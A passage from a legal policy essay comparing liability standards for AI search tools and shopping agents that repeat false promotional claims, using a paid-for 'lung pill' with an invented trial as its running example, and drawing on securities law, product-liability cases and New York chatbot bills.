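An operator could respond to the lung-pill problem by attributing the claim. Its tool could write that several articles rank the pill first and mention a clinical trial, instead of stating that the pill helps the lungs. That sentence is true, and it shows the user that the claim came from elsewhere. But "several articles" suggests independent opinions, although the maker paid for all of them.

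"The maker says a trial supports its pill" would be much more useful, but to write it the operator has to work out who is behind the articles, which source matching doesn't reveal. Adding that the tool found no independent evidence requires searching for that evidence. The most helpful wording therefore depends on checks that this standard was meant to avoid.

Research on other media suggests that attribution has a limited effect even when it is correct. *Emphasizing Publishers Does Not Reduce Misinformation* (2020) reports an experiment with 2,007 Americans. Naming a headline's publisher changed their judgment of its accuracy only when the headline's plausibility conflicted with their trust in the publisher. For example, a plausible headline lost credibility if it came from a distrusted site. Few readers will have any opinion of the sites that published the forty articles.

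Naming the maker gives readers more information, but not all of them will use it. In *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief*, people read about scientific disagreements in which one side sometimes had a vested interest. The interest had a small effect on what people believed, and only those with greater scientific literacy took it into account.

People may also remember a claim but forget where it came from. *Source Memory Is More Accurate for Opinions than for Facts* (Mirny and Spiller, 2025) found, across 13 experiments with 7,510 people, that people remembered who had expressed an opinion better than who had stated a fact. A claim about a trial result is a factual claim, so people forget its source more easily. *Source memory for advertisements* found that people later tended to attribute implausible statements to advertising, whatever label they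 had seen. People may therefore forget that a plausible claim was labelled as an advertisement. None of these experiments tested attribution in AI search answers, where the effect could be larger or smaller.

Attribution mostly shifts the burden to the reader, which can be fair if the wording gives the reader a real reason for doubt. Mahr and Csibra (2021), in *The effect of source claims on statement believability and speaker accountability*, found that the more people believed a statement, the more responsible they held the speaker if it proved false. A court could likewise give an operator credit for wording that makes users appropriately cautious, but not for wording that leaves them just as convinced. Attribution would help an operator less in a defamation case, because American law traditionally holds people liable for repeating an accusation even when they name its source.

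### The case for requiring nothing more

There are good reasons to stop at these lighter standards. Source matching needs no new search, so small companies could afford it. A heavier duty would favor companies like Google, which has its own search engine and can investigate claims more cheaply than its competitors.

A heavier duty could also make useful information harder to find. A small manufacturer's website may be the only source for the ingredients or dimensions of its product. Zhou and colleagues accept that an answer can properly use a company's own specifications if it makes their origin clear. An operator that had to confirm every such detail independently might leave the product out, which would shift the information users receive toward famous brands.

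The most serious concern about a duty to repeat only true claims is the power it would give private companies. A few companies answer questions for billions of people, and each would have to decide what is true. Experts sometimes disagree, and accepted views change. If the largest operators all reject a minority opinion that later proves correct, it will be much harder to find than if one newspaper had refused to print it. Users can argue with a source they can see, but they may never know what an operator has left out.

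Operators already have some of this power, since their systems choose which pages to use and which products to name. A light standard lets them make those choices without explaining or defending them, but it also avoids adding legal pressure to suppress disputed claims. That is an advantage for questions about politics, contested science or the best bicycle. The argument for a light standard is much weaker for the lung pill, because an operator can check whether a public register lists its trial without settling any scientific dispute.

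## Standards that require checking before the answer

Three heavier standards would give an AI intermediary a legal reason to look up the lung-pill trial, which none of the lighter ones does. An adapted due-diligence defense would excuse the operator only if it had investigated the claim. A paid-intermediary standard would require more of operators that earn money from the promoter. Capped strict liability would make the operator pay for false claims, up to a limit, however careful it had been.

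### Proposals from Oxford and New York

*Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, an article by Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell, argues that the law should make companies reduce "careless speech" by their models. The term covers plausible, confident answers that contain inaccuracies, misleading references or bias. According to the University of Oxford (2024), companies would have to build measures including fact checking and confidence scores into their models' output. An answer that accurately repeats a source's false claim is careless speech. A court applying the duty would still have to decide how much checking a particular claim requires.

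New York lawmakers have concentrated on who pays for harm. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) would stop a company that runs a chatbot from disclaiming liability when the chatbot gives a user misleading information that causes financial loss or other harm. The company could not avoid liability by telling users they are talking to a machine, but it could do so by correcting the information and remedying the harm within 30 days of hearing about it. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) has the same wording. BillTrack50's *NY S05668* (2025) lists the Senate bill as in committee from January 2026.

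Under this bill, the operator could refund the price of the lung pill within 30 days and owe nothing more. A user whose illness got worse could still sue, because the separate rule on bodily harm has no such exception. The bill doesn't mention a defense for companies that checked carefully. A court might read it as strict liability, or as only removing the disclaimer and leaving the ordinary rules in place. The drafters seem to have had customer-service chatbots in mind, since the bill also requires answers to match the company's own policies and product details. The bill may not cover AI Overviews, because it defines a chatbot as software that simulates human conversation.

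A second New York bill, SB 7263, deals with chatbots that offer professional advice. Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors* explains that users could sue for their actual losses, and possibly for legal fees if the violation was willful. The law firm expects disputes over what counts as a "substantive" response or as the "practice" of a profession.

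An operator sued under either bill could argue that Section 230 overrides the state law. *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (2026) describes Section 230's application to AI summaries as unsettled, so Congress would probably have to pass a law to make a US duty to check third-party claims secure.

The due-diligence standard described next goes beyond these proposals and combines existing rules in a new way. Its burden of proof and lighter test for experts come from Section 11 of the Securities Act. The idea that the investigation should vary with the circumstances comes from Rule 176, and the focus on a company's whole system comes from the British rule on fake reviews.

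### An adapted due-diligence defense

An operator would be liable if its tool stated a materially misleading claim in its own voice and a user suffered a loss by relying on it. To avoid liability, the operator, like an underwriter, would have to prove that it had made a reasonable investigation and had reasonable grounds to believe the claim.

The words "in its own voice" allow an AI to attribute a claim to its source. If it answers, "the maker cites a trial, but we found no independent record of it," it does not claim that the pill works. Attributing the claim to "several articles" would not be enough.

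How much the operator must check would depend on what is at stake and who made the claim:

| Subject of the claim | Source | Minimum duty |
|---|---|---|
| Little at stake, such as which bicycle is best | Anyone | Match the answer to its source |
| Health, money or legal status | Accountable expert or official record | Match the answer to its source and follow up red flags |
| Health, money or legal status | Anyone else | Look for independent evidence, and tell the user if there is none |

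Which claims need checking should depend on the harm they could do if false, so a claim that a bicycle's brakes passed a safety test belongs in the same category as health claims. Health is a good place to start because, as *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* points out, malpractice law establishes who is responsible for a clinician's harmful advice, but nothing equivalent covers a chatbot. A rule limited to the licensed professions, as in SB 7263, could miss the lung pill, since a shop assistant can recommend a supplement without a medical license.

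An accountable expert is someone who would have to answer for the statement, such as an auditor who has signed an opinion or a pharmacist who publishes advice under their own name and license. A scientist quoted in the maker's article qualifies only if they agreed to be quoted. A preprint does not qualify, as the case of the invented eye disease bixonimania showed.

Some facts would oblige the operator to look further, whoever the source was:

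- everyone who makes the claim appears to have an interest in it
- several pages share text, or accounts published them within hours of each other
- a record that should exist is missing
- a regulator has issued a warning about the product or firm
- someone has already complained about the claim and given reasons.

The operator could then investigate the claim, attribute it with a suitable warning, or leave it out. A flag from an automatic detector would be enough to require a second look at a page but not to reject it, because such detectors also flag many honest pages.

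The operator would also have to keep records of what it checked, when, and what it found. Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* advises AI companies to log prompts, outputs and moderation actions, because a detailed record can help show good faith. Logging every conversation would seriously intrude on privacy, especially when users ask about their health. But most of what the operator needs to record is about the claim, and it can store that without the user's name.

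### Testing the whole system

No operator can investigate every answer by hand, so a court would also need to know how well the system usually works. Vetrugno similarly argues in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that a company board can be accountable for an AI system without understanding every output, as long as the board has the means to control the system.

Suppose testers give a tool 200 false product claims and it catches 170. Its detection rate is 85%, with a margin of error of about five percentage points. The testers should also include 200 true claims, many from small firms, because a tool that rejected every claim would catch all 200 false ones. If the tool wrongly rejects ten of the true claims, its false-alarm rate is 5%, give or take three points.

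Planting false claims on the open web would mislead real people, so testers would need a closed copy of the search system. Wen and colleagues suggest that companies give outside auditors this kind of controlled access, and note that the EU's AI Act already requires national "sandboxes" for supervised testing. They also propose cheaper audits of the live tools, in which auditors send a fixed set of questions daily for two weeks and then weekly. They estimate a cost of $50 to $300, which covers recording which sites and products appear. Checking which claims are true would cost much more.

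Someone also has to decide what score is good enough. For companion chatbots, which simulate a personal relationship, the New York Senate bill would require the state's attorney general to set accuracy levels that are "commercially reasonable and technically feasible" for tasks such as working out whether a user is a minor. A regulator could set and raise the required detection rate for health claims in the same way. A good score would support the operator's defense, but it would not excuse ignoring a red flag in the case before the court.

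### The lung pill under this standard

Suppose a user buys the pill for $40, puts off seeing a doctor and sues. The operator would lose if its records showed only that the answer matched the three articles, or if it had searched for the trial, found nothing and recommended the pill anyway. An operator that doesn't check has no defense under this standard, whereas a rule that punished operators only for passing on claims they knew were misleading would make it safer not to check.

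The operator would win if it had found the trial in a public register under the right product and sponsor, and its checks for copied text and coordinated accounts had raised no doubts. In that case, the maker must have filed false details with the register. The user would bear the loss unless the maker could pay, as investors bear some losses from frauds that careful underwriters miss.

The case would be closer if the operator had found a real trial of the pill's main ingredient at a higher dose. That trial is some evidence, and a reasonable person might mention it. But an answer that presented it as a trial of this pill would be misleading, and the operator's record would prove that it had the correct information.

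Critics of due diligence would expect operators to treat these requirements as paperwork. Partnoy (2001) considers Rule 176 too costly to be useful because courts have to weigh so many circumstances, and knew of no court that had dismissed a Section 11 claim based on it. Fixed minimum checks are cheaper to litigate but easier to satisfy without much thought. An operator might search a register for a misspelled product name and record that it had looked. System tests partly address this because they measure whether false claims get through, regardless of what operators recorded. The testers would have to keep their questions secret and change them often, or operators would prepare for them.

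### Proving reliance and deciding who may sue

Unlike most investors who sue under Section 11, an AI user should have to prove reliance, since a false answer harms nobody unless someone acts on it. *Acting with AI* (2026) suggests looking at the record of the interaction and discusses the *Mata* case, in which lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. A court would ask whether the tool separated generated text from retrieved sources and whether it told the lawyers to verify citations. Their reliance is easier to understand if the tool hid these signals. Lawyers who ignored clear instructions to check would bear most of the blame.

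The links in the lung-pill answer would not help the operator much. Opening them could not have exposed the lie, so it was reasonable to rely on the answer.

The law could presume that a user relied on an answer if they can show that they received it and bought the product soon afterward. The operator could rebut that presumption by showing, for example, that the user had begun by asking where to buy that brand. To make proof easier, the operator could let users save a dated copy of the answer, perhaps through something like the "Why this answer" panel that Wen and colleagues propose.

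Besides proof, the small size of each loss is an obstacle. If 2,000 people each paid $40 for the pill, they lost $80,000 together, but none of them would hire a lawyer to recover $40. A consumer association could sue instead, as in the Hamm case, which CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) classifies as a "cease and desist" claim. Such an order would protect future users but would not compensate earlier ones. Recovering the $80,000 would require a group action or a regulator with the power to order refunds, though someone with a serious injury could sue alone.

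Companies should probably not be able to sue under this standard when an AI tool leaves out their products. The pill's maker would be among the first to try, and the threat of such lawsuits would push operators to repeat doubtful claims.

### Small firms and large operators

Honest small companies could still lose a lot. Partnoy quotes a warning from Randall Thomas and Robert Hansen that investment bankers facing liability may refuse risky clients, "precisely the group of firms most in need of their services". New companies are often risky in this sense only because nobody has written about them yet.

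Suppose famous brands and small firms each make 1,000 true health claims, and independent evidence is available for 900 of the famous brands' claims and 300 of the small firms' claims. A tool that leaves out every claim without such evidence drops 100 claims from famous brands and 700 from small firms. If it instead repeats those claims with a note that it found no independent evidence, all 2,000 stay in its answers. The note still puts small firms at a disadvantage, but it is accurate, and a firm can get it removed by producing evidence.

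For this reason, an honest note should satisfy the duty, and operators should have to review, within a fixed time, any evidence that firms send them. The maker of the lung pill could also send evidence, so the operator would have to check a submitted trial number as carefully as one it found itself. Because none of this obliges an operator to mention a small firm at all, the system tests need to count true claims that the tool leaves out.

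The standard could also protect the largest AI companies from competition. A checking system that costs $10 million a year adds a tenth of a cent to each answer for an operator that gives 10 billion answers, but $1 for one that gives 10 million. Partnoy describes how underwriters prefer prestigious law firms because hiring less reputable ones might weaken the underwriters' defense, so the rule lets leading firms charge more. AI startups might likewise feel they had to buy their checks from whichever supplier the courts had already approved.

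The New York Senate bill's rules for companion chatbots would have the attorney general consider a company's size, money and technical ability. This makes sense for expensive system tests, but less so for looking up a clinical trial before recommending a pill, because the lookup costs very little and a false answer from a small company does the user just as much harm. A public service that answered such queries for every operator would reduce the advantage large companies have.

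### How far the law can regulate an answer

American courts might strike down part of this standard as a restriction on free speech. Defamation law once imposed strict liability, but *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes a modern trend toward requiring fault, ranging from negligence to recklessness. It argues that the same principles already cover language models, because the question is whether people made a design error or kept publishing something they knew was false. The due-diligence standard still requires fault, but operators must prove they were not at fault. An American operator would probably challenge that burden first. Congress could respond by leaving the burden of proof with the user and requiring the operator to hand over its records, though this would make cases harder for users to win.

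In an article introduction reprinted in the Volokh Conspiracy's *Negligent AI Speech*, the law professor Jane Bambauer observes that careless speech has always been very common and that people often give bad advice. The law does not hold a friend liable for recommending a useless pill, and the court in *Winter* did not hold the publisher of the mushroom guide liable. An AI intermediary advises many more people than a friend does and can check claims more easily, but these differences support a duty only for claims that are easy to check.

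In *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots*, Bhardwaj argues that chatbots deserve no free-speech protection because they don't vote, deliberate or dissent. But Bhardwaj also writes that free speech protects people as listeners, and the users of an AI tool are listeners. A rule that made the tool silent about every disputed treatment would affect those users even if the tool had no rights.

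The duty to check before answering would be easiest to defend if it covered only facts that someone can look up, such as whether a trial took place or a firm has a license. It would not cover political opinions. When experts disagree about a treatment, the tool could meet the standard by reporting the disagreement, so the operator would not have to decide who was right.

### When the operator earns from the promoter

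Payment strengthens the case for a duty, partly because American law protects advertising less than other speech. Qiu and Mei collected the companies' own descriptions of how they made money from AI answers as of May 2026:

| Service | Documented commercial features |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Labeled ads below answers for some users on the Free and Go plans; advertisers pay by view or click |
| Microsoft Copilot | Ads below the answer, with an "ad voice" explaining their connection to the conversation |
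| Google AI Overviews | Search and shopping ads above, below and, in some markets, within the overview |
| Meta AI | A shopping mode; conversations may influence ads on Meta's other services |
| Perplexity | Purchases inside the tool; advertisers cannot pay to appear among related products |
| Claude | No ads or paid product placements |

OpenAI states that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. But the maker of the lung pill could still buy an ad below an answer that already recommends its pill because of the forty articles, and OpenAI would then earn money from a user's interest in a false claim. If ads did begin to influence answers, many users would not notice. In one study cited by Qiu and Mei, 49% of people could not detect ads embedded in a chatbot's text.

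A paid-intermediary standard could impose stricter duties the more closely the operator's payment is tied to the sale. This is again a new combination rather than an existing proposal. An operator that sold advertising to a maker would have to treat the maker's claims as coming from an interested source and look for independent evidence even when little was at stake. An operator that took a referral fee would also have to obtain the maker's evidence before recommending the product. It can insist on this because, like an underwriter, it has a contract with the maker and can refuse the business. An operator that took the order or the payment would have to refund the price of a product sold on a false claim, however careful it had been.

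California courts have moved toward this last rule for dangerous products. Buchalter (2026) describes *Bolger v. Amazon.com*, in which an appeals court held that Amazon could be strictly liable for a defective laptop battery that another company sold on its site. Justia's *Loomis v. Amazon.com LLC* summarizes a similar ruling about a hoverboard, in which the court stressed that Amazon had taken the order, accepted the payment and passed the order on. But those products were allegedly defective, while the lung pill may be harmless and match its label except for the invented trial. A new law would therefore have to extend the principle from defects to false claims.

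The law should also make the duty to check depend on who receives money. Martin (2021), in *A Gatekeeper Approach to Product Liability for Amazon*, explains that Amazon had routinely avoided strict liability by structuring its business to fall outside the legal definitions of "seller" and "distributor". AI operators could do the same if the duty depended on similar definitions. They might also disguise referral fees as payments for data or consulting, so the rule would have to cover all income from the maker and from agencies acting for it.

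Suppose the operator earns a 10% commission on the 2,000 bottles, or $8,000. If only one buyer in twenty claims a refund, the operator pays out $4,000 and still profits from the false claim. Making the operator give up the whole commission as well would remove that profit, even if no buyer complained to it and a regulator discovered the false claim instead.

In court, the operator would lose its defense if it had taken the commission without asking for the trial report. It would keep its defense against claims for a delayed diagnosis if it had obtained a convincing report, confirmed the registration and contacted the hospital named in the report, even if it later learned that the maker had forged everything. It would still have to refund the $40.

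Operators would pass the cost of these checks on to sellers. A $500 review adds a cent to each bottle if the maker sells 50,000 and $5 if it sells 100. The added cost would hardly affect famous brands, but a small maker might give up on paid referrals. Its product could still appear in ordinary answers, where the operator earns nothing from the mention and the standard duty applies.

### Agents that buy for the user

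Schneier and Sanders point to a partnership between Visa and OpenAI to build personal agents that can make purchases, and ask whether Visa will take responsibility for a purchase the user didn't want. If a user tells such an agent to "buy something for my lungs", the agent may choose a pill without showing the user any answer. Warnings and links are useless in that case because the user has nothing to read before the purchase.

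The legal test would have to cover acting on a claim as well as stating it. Reliance is much easier to prove, since the agent itself relied on the articles. The agent's choices can also exclude more than a biased search page does. Qiu and Mei note that an agent that selects one travel-booking service removes every offer available only on the others, whereas a search engine that favors its own service usually still lists rivals lower down.

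Disclosing a promotion to the agent may even backfire. A study cited by Qiu and Mei found that AI shopping agents penalized items labeled "Sponsored" and rewarded those the platform endorsed. A maker that labels its promotion honestly would then lose sales to one that hides it in forty articles.

An agent funded only by the user's subscription avoids the conflict of interest, but it still spends the user's money. For health products and investments, the operator should have to complete the checks before paying, or hold the order until the user has seen the results. An agent buying printer paper could reasonably skip this step.

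### Strict liability with a cap

Under the third standard, the operator could be liable however careful it had been. The user would have to prove that the claim was false, that the tool gave it in its own voice or acted on it, and that the user lost money or suffered harm as a result. For the lung pill, the user would need the tool's answer, a receipt and evidence that no trial took place. The operator could win by proving that the trial was real or that the user had bought the pill before asking. A forged entry in the register would not excuse the operator, although it would under the due-diligence standard.

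Schneier and Sanders favor full liability for operators and accept that some uses of AI would become unprofitable. They calculate that a 10% error rate over 5 trillion Google searches a year means 16,000 wrong summaries a second. That figure is far too high because it assumes every search produces an AI Overview, and they agree that most of the errors are harmless. But even if only a tiny share cause harm, the damages could be enormous, which is the reason for a cap.

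Coffee's cap, a multiple of the gatekeeper's revenue from the client, would not work here even if it were based on the revenue from each answer. Partnoy calculated that ten times the average audit fee was $13 million, not far below the average securities settlement at the time. With the same multiple, an AI operator that earns 2 cents from an answer would owe at most 20 cents for a $40 bottle. A revenue cap also stays the same whether the fraud costs investors $100 or $100 million. If the operator takes a commission, the cap creates another problem, because doubling the commission for a maker it suspects would also double its maximum liability.

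Partnoy's percentage can work if it applies to the user's loss, since the wrongdoer may never pay anything. If the operator pays a share s of each loss, then in the earlier example of a $40 average harm, repeating claims unchecked would cost it $2.00 × s per claim, checking them would cost about $0.025 + $0.40 × s, and leaving them all out would cost $0.10. Checking is the cheapest policy when s is between about 1.6% and 19%. The operator would repeat claims unchecked if its share were below that range and leave them out if it were above.

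A 10% share falls within that range, but the user would recover only $4 of a $40 loss. As with full damages, the incentive would disappear if few users claimed, so collective claims matter even more under this standard than under due diligence.

The law could set a minimum share of losses that operators must pay and let them promise more, as in Partnoy's plan for securities. The operator of an AI tool could promise to pay 30% of losses from false health claims, and users could compare that with a rival's promise of the minimum. Coffee doubted that the few large audit firms would compete this way, and the AI market also has few large operators. Insurance could further weaken deterrence since, as Partnoy acknowledges, liability would not deter gatekeepers that could insure all their risks.

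The greatest danger of this standard is that operators will leave products out of their answers, much as the rating agencies withdrew their ratings from offering documents. An operator could still protect itself by honestly noting that evidence is missing, but omitting the product is simpler. In the United States, strict liability for unpaid answers would also conflict with the trend toward requiring fault for harmful speech. Strict liability is easier to justify when the operator handles the sale, because it then acts as a merchant as well as a speaker and owes no more than the refund.

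### The six standards compared

| Standard | Trigger | Burden of proof | Catches faithful relay? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings and links | Every answer | Complainant shows that the warning or links were missing | No | Users have to do the checking, and few do |
| Acting on complaints | A report that a claim is false or unlawful | Complainant identifies the claim and gives reasons | Only after a complaint, and only if the operator must investigate the claim itself | Harm before the first complaint; removal of honest criticism |
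| Source matching | Every statement in an answer | Complainant shows a mismatch between answer and source | No | False confidence in answers that match false sources |
| Adapted due diligence | A misleading claim in the tool's own voice that harms a user | User proves the claim, reliance and loss; operator proves a reasonable investigation | Yes, unless a reasonable investigation would have missed the lie and the operator made one | Disputes over what is reasonable; disadvantage to little-known firms and small operators |
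| Paid intermediary | Income from the promoter, or a purchase made for the user | Operator proves that it obtained and checked the promoter's evidence; no defense against refunds if it handled the sale | Yes, with the same exception for losses beyond the refund | Higher fees for small sellers; disguised payments |
| Capped strict liability | A false claim in the tool's own voice, or one it acts on, that harms a user | User proves falsity, reliance and loss; the operator's care is irrelevant | Yes, up to the cap | Silence about risky subjects; only partial compensation |
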